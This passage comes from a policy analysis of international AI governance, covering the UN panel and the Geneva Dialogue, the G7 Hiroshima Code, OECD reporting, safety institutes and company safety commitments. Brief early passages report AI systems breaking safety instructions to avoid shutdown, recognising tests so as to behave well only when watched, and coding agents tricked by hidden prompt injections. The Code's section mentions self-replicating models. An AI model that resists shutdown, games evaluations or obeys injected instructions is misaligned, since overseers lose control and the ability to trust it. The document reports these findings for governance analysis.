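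The panel's concern about control is mainly about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The panel found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Testing is a weak defence against this, because some models can recognise a test, and a model that behaves well only when it detects one would pass. The panel also expects control to become harder as AI does more of the work of building AI. Developers reportedly use it to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters think this will speed up progress towards systems that could outsmart the people supervising them.

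The evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete. In a few weeks, Anthropic's Mythos and other models found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers limited access to the models because attackers could exploit such flaws, though defenders could also repair them. Agents are also targets. Attackers who hid instructions in documents and code tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts.

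The panel was less certain about biological and chemical weapons. It cited studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but included this among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

Severe risk is the main subject of only one of the twelve paragraphs in the report's executive summary and, by a rough count, five of the 36 pages that follow. The rest covers subjects such as jobs, schools, farming, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. The panel still took severe risk seriously. It called AI agents a "step change" for governance and urged societies not to build or deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm".

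These passages describe particular dangers, so they would be at level 2 on the strength scale if governments had adopted them in a declaration. But no government had to accept them, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, gave one of the starkest warnings. He said in a United Nations press release that science could offer no guarantee against "catastrophic harm" from increasingly capable AI, whether the system acted by itself or somebody misused it. The panel as a whole made a narrower statement about guarantees. It concerns whether agents obey instructions, and an agent can disobey without causing a catastrophe.

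According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the Dialogue's opening, the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that for the members to agree, the most contested findings had needed the most evidence. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Scientists who write by consensus can therefore also produce a cautious text. Weak evidence limited what they could agree on, whereas a government can refuse a warning however good the evidence is.

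### Why the panel made no recommendations

The panel's mandate requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive", which left it little room to make recommendations. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs also defended this limit, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. Bengio told delegates in Geneva that making policy was their job. Then, speaking for himself, he called the present course of AI development "seriously dangerous" and said governments needed to "wake up".

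The panel did not always clearly separate evidence from advice. It wrote that AI agents require action, that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that coordinated international standards could prevent a race to the bottom. It did not say which systems governments should forbid. One member, Qinghua Lu of the Australian research agency CSIRO, went further during a discussion in Geneva. She said that countries should agree on common principles, including that nobody may deploy a system whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the government. The ministers in Seoul had planned thresholds but had not said that systems exceeding them could not be deployed.

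Critics questioned the panel's independence within days. Tanner and colleagues cite an article that Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published in Tech Policy Press on 8 July, under a title saying that the report "does not establish its independence". Dignum had moderated a discussion at the Dialogue the day before.

As formal safeguards, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content. There are still grounds for caution, because the panel started from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale and called a UN platform for talks with AI developers a "promising option". A body created by the UN has an obvious interest in both claims. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the working group on safe and trusted AI for India's summit, is also a panel member.

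Dependence on companies for evidence may matter more for severe risk. The panel pointed out that developers design most safety tests and largely choose which results government experts see. Even if its members were free of outside pressure, they could still lack the evidence they need. None of this suggests that they exaggerated the danger, and exaggeration is less likely because 40 people from different fields had to agree.

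### What governments said in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In his opening speech, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities and called for "common baselines for frontier systems", with common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. But he devoted most of his remarks on safety to children, and proposed a pledge by companies to test any AI system that a child can reach. Ressa described three findings. One was the discovery of old software flaws, and the other two were closer to everyday life, namely dangerous medical mistranslations and the death of a 14-year-old boy after months of conversation with a chatbot.

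Tanner and colleagues report that the US sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. China put more visible effort into a conference it hosted in Shanghai later that month, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

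Severe risk was most likely to come up in the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which lasted almost three hours on the second day. But the organisers had combined safety with "interoperability", the ability of different countries' rules, tests and technical systems to work together, and most of the prepared questions were about interoperability. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session, includes contributions on customs checks for parcels, weather forecasts, electricity standards and the role of cities.

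The US and Chinese governments did not speak in this session. About a dozen other governments did, and none described a catastrophe, a biological weapon or a system escaping human control. France came closest when its delegate said that companies were withdrawing some models because they were "too dangerous to put in anyone's hands", and called for independent evaluation before release. The UK had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley less than three years earlier, but its minister, Seema Malhotra, described the country's work on testing frontier AI without saying what it was testing for.

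Developing countries spoke mainly about who sets the rules. Pakistan's delegate objected that a few states and companies were writing safety standards for everyone else. He said that a country "cannot trust what it cannot assess" and that the ability to evaluate AI should count as part of safety. Brazil defended each state's right to regulate in its own way. Bangladesh asked for binding legal obligations and an equal voice for developing countries. South Africa warned that uncoordinated governance could reinforce existing inequalities.

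Pakistan's argument suggests a possible bargain of the kind the coalition claim describes. If capacity-building included training and equipment for testing frontier models, governments that ranked capacity-building first and groups that ranked safety first could support the same programme. No government in the session proposed this bargain.

Only two speakers used the word "catastrophic", and neither represented a government. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report said that AI might lower the barriers to biological attacks, and that poor risk management could lead to "even catastrophic harms". Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, said that people instinctively turn to catastrophic risk when they discuss safety, but that the most widespread harm is already here, in a world where nobody can tell what is real.

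Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, also warned that agents could cause severe harm before a human had time to intervene, and called for red lines that everyone helps to define. The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, repeated the panel's finding that nobody can guarantee agents will follow instructions, and applied it to decisions about holding or clearing a shipment.

Speaking time is scarce, unlike space in a declaration, so the session's broad agenda, which included subjects such as weather forecasts, probably reduced the attention given to severe risk. That breadth doesn't explain why governments said so little about it. Each delegate who spoke could have raised the panel's warning in a sentence, and several quoted other parts of the report or of the discussion. They may have thought other subjects more urgent, or preferred to avoid a dispute.

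Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, co-chaired the session. Finlay opened it by asking for precautionary action on "the most severe risks", but neither co-chair mentioned those risks when they listed their main conclusions at the end. Their conclusions did include independent testing, disclosure by companies and shared reporting of incidents, all of which could help to prevent a catastrophe, provided that the tests cover the right dangers.

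### How safety disappeared from the main points

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page Co-Chairs' Summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" they observed:

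- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need inclusive and interoperable approaches, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on them.

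These points follow the Dialogue's four sessions fairly closely. The sessions covered opportunities, capacity gaps, human rights, and safety combined with interoperability, but the points include only interoperability from the last one. The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the original wording, and the closest references to danger are to AI's "risks" in general and to harm to children.

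CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists similar recurring themes from the summary and also omits severe risk. A list of main themes can omit a subject discussed elsewhere, so these lists are evidence of what the co-chairs thought participants agreed on, not of everything the co-chairs heard.

According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for the summary to include red lines prohibiting mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence include no prohibitions.

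Like the UK's summary of the Bletchley talks, the Co-Chairs' Summary is not a negotiated text, so governments did not bracket disputed wording or approve the text through a silence procedure. A reluctant government could complain to López and Tammsaar but could not veto their wording, so Underdal's law does not explain this omission well.

The decision to look for convergence is a better explanation. A subject qualifies for a list of points of convergence if many participants raise it and few object, and almost no government had raised severe risk in the safety session. The co-chairs could have reported severe risk as a concern of scientists or as a matter of disagreement, but neither would have fit the heading they chose. More broadly, the Center on International Cooperation notes that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to move beyond "the lowest common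 denominator".

The success of child protection suggests that a crowded agenda does not alone decide which topics get lost. None of the seven themes in the Assembly's resolution names children, and one is devoted to safe AI, yet child protection reached the main points and safety did not. Guterres had made child protection a personal campaign, the harms were already documented, and no government was likely to speak against it. As a topic, severe risk had the scientists' backing but lacked these advantages, especially since the US openly opposed global AI governance.

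| Stage, 2026 | Whose words | What they contain on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Governments and other groups | Safety ranked first by most groups outside government, with no severe risk named in the themes |
| Panel's report, 1 July | 40 scientists and other experts | "Catastrophic outcomes", loss of control, cyberattacks and possible biological misuse |
| Opening session, 6 July | Guterres and the panel's co-chairs | Common baselines for frontier systems, and a warning that AI may not follow instructions |
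| Safety session, 7 July | Governments and other groups | Catastrophic harm named by two speakers from outside government |
| Areas of convergence, 8 September | The Dialogue's co-chairs | None named |

The table does not show dilution in the strict sense, because it lists statements by different people rather than drafts of one text, and the resolution behind the process was already at level 0. Governments had never made a promise on severe risk in this forum, so they did not withdraw one in Geneva.

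The panel can return to the subject without asking them, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Before then, according to Tanner and colleagues, it plans to publish shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work. The governance brief could cover safety tests for frontier models, but none of the three is about severe risk.

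## Why did the G7's Hiroshima texts name severe risks, and did they last?

Governments said little about catastrophe in Geneva, but almost three years earlier the G7 had listed several ways AI could cause one. Its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues published by Brookings. In a statement on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders welcomed two documents for developers of advanced AI. The Guiding Principles have 11 points, and the Code of Conduct sets out 11 matching actions, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology with links to the documents.

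### Why seven governments agreed quickly

The drafters had less than six months, but they built the Code on the OECD's existing AI principles, which the G7 countries already supported. Inflection, an American developer, noted in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code also built on promises companies had made at the White House that July. Those promises covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The G7 could therefore reuse a list that leading American companies had accepted, and the US had little reason to object to wording it had helped to write.

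The small membership also made agreement easier. China did not take part, and no member made help with computing power or training a condition for discussing safety. The members differed on regulation, since the EU was negotiating a binding AI law while the US and Japan relied mainly on voluntary measures. They avoided that dispute by writing that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the Code.

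The G7 members also asked far more of companies than of themselves. Under Underdal's law, the least enthusiastic member limits what a group can agree on, but even that member could accept a detailed text if it didn't have to change any of its own laws.

### What the Code asks of developers

Under the first action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, companies test their systems with several kinds of danger in mind. Five of them could involve harm on a very large scale:

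| Danger | Wording in the Code |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | AI could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" |
| Cyberattack | AI could enable "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
| Interference with infrastructure | "the capacity to control physical systems" |
| Self-replication | Models "making copies of themselves" or "training other models" |
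| Chain reaction | Effects on "up to an entire city" |

This list is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration and, unlike the Seoul ministers' account of severe risks, includes nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. But the Code does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "loss of control". It lists self-replication without explaining that people could lose control of a system that copies itself, because shutting down one copy would leave the others running.

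The Code asks developers to have both their own staff and independent outsiders test a system, particularly before release, and to watch for misuse and incidents after release. It asks them to publish a report on each significant new system, including the results of safety evaluations, and to share information about dangerous capabilities with other developers and, where appropriate, with public authorities. It also asks them to protect model weights from theft, including by employees.

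In one sentence, the governments went further and said that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This could in principle rule out releasing a dangerous model, but they did not define a substantial risk or say who would decide whether a system posed one. Companies promise only to "devote attention" to the listed dangers "as appropriate".

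The Code's agenda is also broad. Its list of risks includes bias, invasion of privacy and disinformation. Elsewhere in the Code, the G7 asked companies to label AI-generated content, protect personal data and copyright, support technical standards, and prioritize AI that helps with the climate crisis, global health and education. The Code still includes the passage on weapons, perhaps because, like the Seoul ministerial statement, it had no fixed length.

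The Code is at level 3 on the strength scale. Companies that adopt it promise to test for specific severe risks, and the governments promised to develop proposals for monitoring whether companies comply.

### From the Code to a questionnaire

The governments kept that promise. Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, made carrying out the Code a priority. Under a declaration that ministers adopted in Trento that March, the G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to design a way to monitor the Code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). After a trial that summer, the OECD launched its voluntary reporting framework at the Paris summit in February 2025.

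The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* began as a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven sections. In it, companies explain how they classify risks, "such as unreasonable risks", how they test systems before release and how they protect model weights. They also describe their work on content labelling, digital literacy and the UN's development goals.

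The questionnaire does not mention biological weapons or self-replication, so a company could answer every question without discussing either. The closest term it uses is "systemic risks", which can cover much milder problems. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early summary of the answers, gives large-scale misuse and "societal bias" as its examples of systemic risk.

The framework still reaches level 4 because it is a standing procedure for monitoring a Code that names severe risks. The procedure is weak in other ways. Companies choose whether to take part and how much to reveal, and the OECD publishes their answers without judging whether their safeguards work.

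### What the first companies reported

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, and the total had reached 24 by late November 2025. According to Bogen and colleagues, nine were Japanese, seven were American, and the other eight came from six countries. Their list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. Participation was therefore good among leading American developers but incomplete, and many of the other participants, including a private school in South Korea, had no frontier model to report on.

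The OECD found some evidence that companies were preparing for severe risks. In *G7 AI transparency reporting*, its summary of the first 20 reports, developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. A few participants were also exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

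The reports were much less useful for judging whether these safeguards worked. Bogen and colleagues reviewed all 24, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described tests but rarely gave results, and most did not clearly separate current measures from planned ones. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and Anthropic's had 10.

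The length of an answer is a poor measure of openness, because some developers answered by linking to longer safety documents. These links make answers harder to compare, especially if the company later changes the linked page. Some frontier developers were also vague about how their published policies worked in practice. A reader could learn that a company had a threshold for help with biological weapons, but not how close its latest model was to crossing it.

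According to the OECD's summary, participants strongly objected to ranking the reports because this could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. That concern is reasonable in a voluntary system, where a company that admits to a weakness may look worse than a competitor that reports nothing. But without rankings, publication can put less pressure on a careless developer.

### What changed in May 2026

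The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. Severe risk receives more attention in its questions than in the previous version's, although the OECD's public announcements emphasised small and medium-sized businesses and its press release described the revision as extending the framework "beyond large model developers" (OECD, 2026).

In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, companies can now indicate that they have set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The examples given are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities". Participating companies must also explain how they decide when a severe risk would become "unreasonable" if it were not adequately reduced. A footnote refers to the promises companies made in Seoul. Other new questions cover AI agents, including whether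 operators can interrupt an agent or withdraw its permissions.

The same revision added subjects from New Delhi. Companies can report whether they test models in under-represented languages, and must say whether they publish statistics on how people use AI. The OECD thus broadened the questionnaire while making it more specific about severe risk. Version 2.0 is more clearly at level 4 than the original because it no longer relies on general terms such as "systemic risks".

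The new form still leaves a large gap. *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of how large companies respond to AI risks, points out that the form has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. Developers may, but need not, give examples of situations in which their models could pose an intolerable risk. A company without formal thresholds can describe its general decision-making instead.

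Participation has grown slowly. When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon (OECD, 2026). Meta was not on the list, nor was Anthropic, which had reported in 2025. The OECD had published answers from 31 organisations by 2 October, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Seven were Japanese companies, the same number as in the first round.

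Support among governments has spread faster. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members back the aims of the process, had 69 countries and the EU on its list by August 2026. These governments could support the Code without renegotiating it, so the group could grow without giving newcomers a chance to weaken the text.

### What the leaders wrote about instead

The leaders' own texts shifted toward the use of AI. In October 2023, they wrote in general terms about managing risks and protecting people, and left the specific dangers to the Code. At Apulia in June 2024, they still backed the process and the planned reporting framework, but they also wanted an action plan on AI in the workplace. A year later at Kananaskis, in Canada, their statement "AI for Prosperity" concentrated on helping public services and smaller companies adopt AI, and on meeting AI's demand for energy.

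At Évian in June 2026, the leaders adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues report that none mentioned the Hiroshima process, although the OECD had launched version 2.0 less than three weeks earlier. The most detailed AI commitments concerned children. The leaders wanted companies to build in safety from the start and adapt chatbots to a user's age, and they wanted compatible rules across their countries. They also promised coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

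Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Sharing this information could help with severe risks, for example if one country warned the others that criminals had used a model to attack a power grid. But it could equally concern smaller failures, and discussing incident sharing is a weaker step than promising to do it.

Access to frontier models was a more immediate worry for several governments. Days before the summit, the US had barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, which forced the company to withdraw them from all customers. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due to join a lunch on the "safe,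 rapid and effective deployment" of AI. Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

The change of government in Washington is a better explanation for this shift than new members, because the G7 had none. It came between the Apulia and Kananaskis summits and brought in an administration that put growth ahead of safety. Each presidency also chose its own priorities, and France's included child safety. Leaders may have seen no need to mention a process that their ministers and the OECD were already running. Their silence at Évian is therefore evidence that they gave the Code lower priority, not that they decided to abandon it.

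The G7's digital ministers continued to discuss severe risks. In their declaration of May 2026, they praised the revision of the reporting framework. When they met online on 20 October, the French chair's statement covered unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, as well as malicious cyber activity and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. 春夏冬 reports that the ministers also discussed what developers could do to reduce such risks before releasing a model. The US took part, so its government had not ruled out discussing severe risks in this group, although the statement was the chair's and not a joint declaration.

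The same meeting shows how a small group can keep a sensitive subject separate from a broader agenda. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the ministers to discuss protecting young people, but only the G7 members and the OECD took part in the session on AI security.

Heads of government may be regaining interest too. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), dated 9 November, opens with a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and secure, as well as useful and widely available.

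The October statement also raised the possibility of a high-level G7 group to coordinate the response to serious, fast-moving developments in frontier AI, but the ministers did not decide to create one. Separate groups for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs now each handle part of this work. A new group could connect them when a dangerous model appeared, which the OECD's questionnaire cannot do.

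## What outlasted the declarations?

The OECD questionnaire continued after G7 leaders stopped mentioning it, and several products of the early AI summits have also lasted longer than the language that accompanied them. Four were still active in 2026: a scientific report, a group of national institutes, a set of company promises and a shared research agenda. Different organizations are responsible for them, and some have lost the support of important governments.

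### A scientific report with a British owner

Governments backed the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The field moves too fast for a yearly report, so the team also publishes shorter updates, such as *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which covers technical safeguards.

The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*) and owns the copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine secretariat staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The writers had full discretion over the content. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback, so no government can veto a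 finding. The UK's power lies in deciding whether to commission another edition.

The report's scope narrowed in the 2026 edition, while the summits' agendas were growing. After consultations, Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement broader assessments, including the UN panel's. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but kept cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

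The report also seems to have lost American backing. In November 2025 Bengio listed 30 countries on the advisory panel. By February there were 29, without the United States. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, in the commentator's newsletter equitablefutures, the US had backed the first edition and declined to back the second. China stayed on the panel. The scientific loss was limited, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed drafts, but the government with the most influence over those companies no longer took part in the report.

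### A research agenda from Singapore

The Safety Report describes what scientists know, and a related project sets out what they should study next. Singapore started the project in April 2025, when it brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Safety Report and sorts research problems into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building it to behave as intended, and monitoring and controlling it after release.

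People from 13 countries attended a second meeting in May 2026. In the resulting report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand misuse and failures, because prevention had not stopped a rise in incidents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, one of which is that an operator should be able to interrupt an agent. The new edition gives more room to sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health, but it also bluntly warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years".

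The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean government agency, runs the secretariat with two non-profits, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. A steering committee made up mostly of scientists oversees the content. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

That range of participants is easier to achieve because the agenda commits nobody to anything. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call it "not a policy document". A need for agreed risk thresholds recurs in every area of their agenda, and ministers in Seoul had already set themselves the task of agreeing on them.

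### Institutes that changed their names

The UK and the US announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan established its own three months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) points out that none of the three had regulatory powers.

The British institute has the more secure funding. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, has allocated it £60 million a year until 2029–30, down from £66 million in 2025–26. The institute has replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", but says it still tests leading systems before public release.

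The American institute has changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that its tasks would include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In 2026 it took a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its official page at NIST, the standards agency it belongs to. The page repeats much of the 2025 wording with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second change was mostly in vocabulary.

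The centre still works on severe risks. Its mandate lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, though not loss of control. NIST (2026) announced new testing agreements in May 2026 and explained that developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got around them. But IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at only $15 million. The centre also lacks a basis in law, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that giving it one would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

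In June 2026 a US senator wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter also notes that a recent executive order had given tasks to the Treasury and the National Security Agency. Publication did not stop altogether. NIST's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and in late November the centre published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. Neither shows whether the centre may still publish unfavourable results about an American model.

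### A network without "safety" in its title

Ten members launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said it was building on the Seoul Statement of Intent and hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". This is one of the clearest cases of a summit text leading to a working body, even though that text is at level 0 on the strength scale.

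In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. It presents the work as a way to build trust in AI and encourage people to adopt it.

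All ten members stayed, including the US, which may explain the neutral title. The new focus also makes scientific sense, because two institutes can't compare results from the same test if they run it with different settings. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. An evaluator could use it to test whether a model helps with nerve agents or whether it gives good tax advice. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

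### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Ritchie and colleagues trace the idea to policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model. They would publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit.

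Unlike the ministers in Seoul, the companies promised to respond to dangerous results. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its model has reached them.

Outside groups have checked compliance in different ways. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, reported nine days after the Paris summit began that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not met every part of the promise.

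By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the other eight included all three Chinese signatories. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* doesn't count these as frameworks for severe risk.

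Publishing a policy is only part of the promise, and METR also recorded what each policy contains. Nine companies had set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. METR did not judge whether these companies had followed their policies.

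*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies never promised to meet aviation's standards, so these scores don't measure compliance. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

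Companies also revise their policies. Anthropic had published nine versions by 2026, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Revision is sensible in a new field, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Several had also begun to measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited five leading developers with fuller frameworks but found that these had "weak teeth".

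### New promises in New Delhi

At the fourth summit, companies made another set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These concern data on how people use AI and tests of how well models work in different languages. Both would help a government plan for changes in employment or schooling, but neither deals with severe risk.

The New Delhi promises added to the Seoul promises and did not replace them. Anthropic has revised its safety framework several times since the New Delhi summit, and the OECD's questionnaire of May 2026 includes questions based on both sets. A company can keep both, because it can measure how people use chatbots and also test whether its models help with weapons. Still, governments at the summits had turned to other topics, and in New Delhi they did not ask the eight companies without a framework to explain why they had none.

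### From promises to law

When the companies signed their voluntary commitments in Seoul, Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Two jurisdictions soon adopted such measures. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

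| Duty | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one | Supply one to the AI Office | Publish one and comply with it |
| Thresholds | Set levels of intolerable risk | Define measurable risk tiers, at least one not yet reached | Describe thresholds for catastrophic capabilities |
| Legal force | None | A way to show compliance with the AI Act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

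METR prints clauses from the Code and SB 53 beside the companies' policies, and the two are closely similar, though that alone doesn't show that lawmakers copied anything. Stelling and colleagues go further and write that legislation uses the frameworks "as a source and point of reference", which is evidence that the companies' documents influenced the law. But three of those companies had written frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit and the laws could both have borrowed from those earlier frameworks.

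The Seoul summit probably helped turn the practice of a few companies into an industry norm, giving lawmakers an existing practice to require. Only three of the 12 policies existed before the summit, though some of the other nine companies might have published theirs anyway. By 2026 the law was also influencing company policies, as the Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU.

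The law also has a weakness that the promises had. Under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

### What the survivors have in common

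| Product | Who provides money or staff | Who controls the mandate | Main change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government, with staff from Mila | The UK commissions it, and independent writers decide the content | Narrower scope, and no American panel member |
| Institutes and their network | Each member government | Each government, with the UK as coordinator | New names in London and Washington, and a focus on measurement |
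| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | The companies | Each company | Twelve published policies, and similar duties in law |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government and two non-profits | The organisers and a steering committee | A fourth research area and principles for agents |

None of these products needed the next summit's host to renew it. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul needed the host to renew them because nobody was responsible for writing them between summits, and they disappeared in Paris. Thresholds were also harder to agree on than a report that obliges no government to act, so this comparison is limited.

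Money seems to matter less than having a named owner. The American centre has survived on a small budget, and the company commitments have no common budget. Technical staff help because they produce something that governments and companies want for their own reasons. For example, an administration that dislikes global AI governance may still want to know whether a model can find flaws in its military's software.

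Having one owner is also risky. The same British institute provides most of the Safety Report's secretariat and represents the UK in the network it coordinates. If a future UK government cut the institute's budget, both the report and the network would suffer.

### Survival with less political influence

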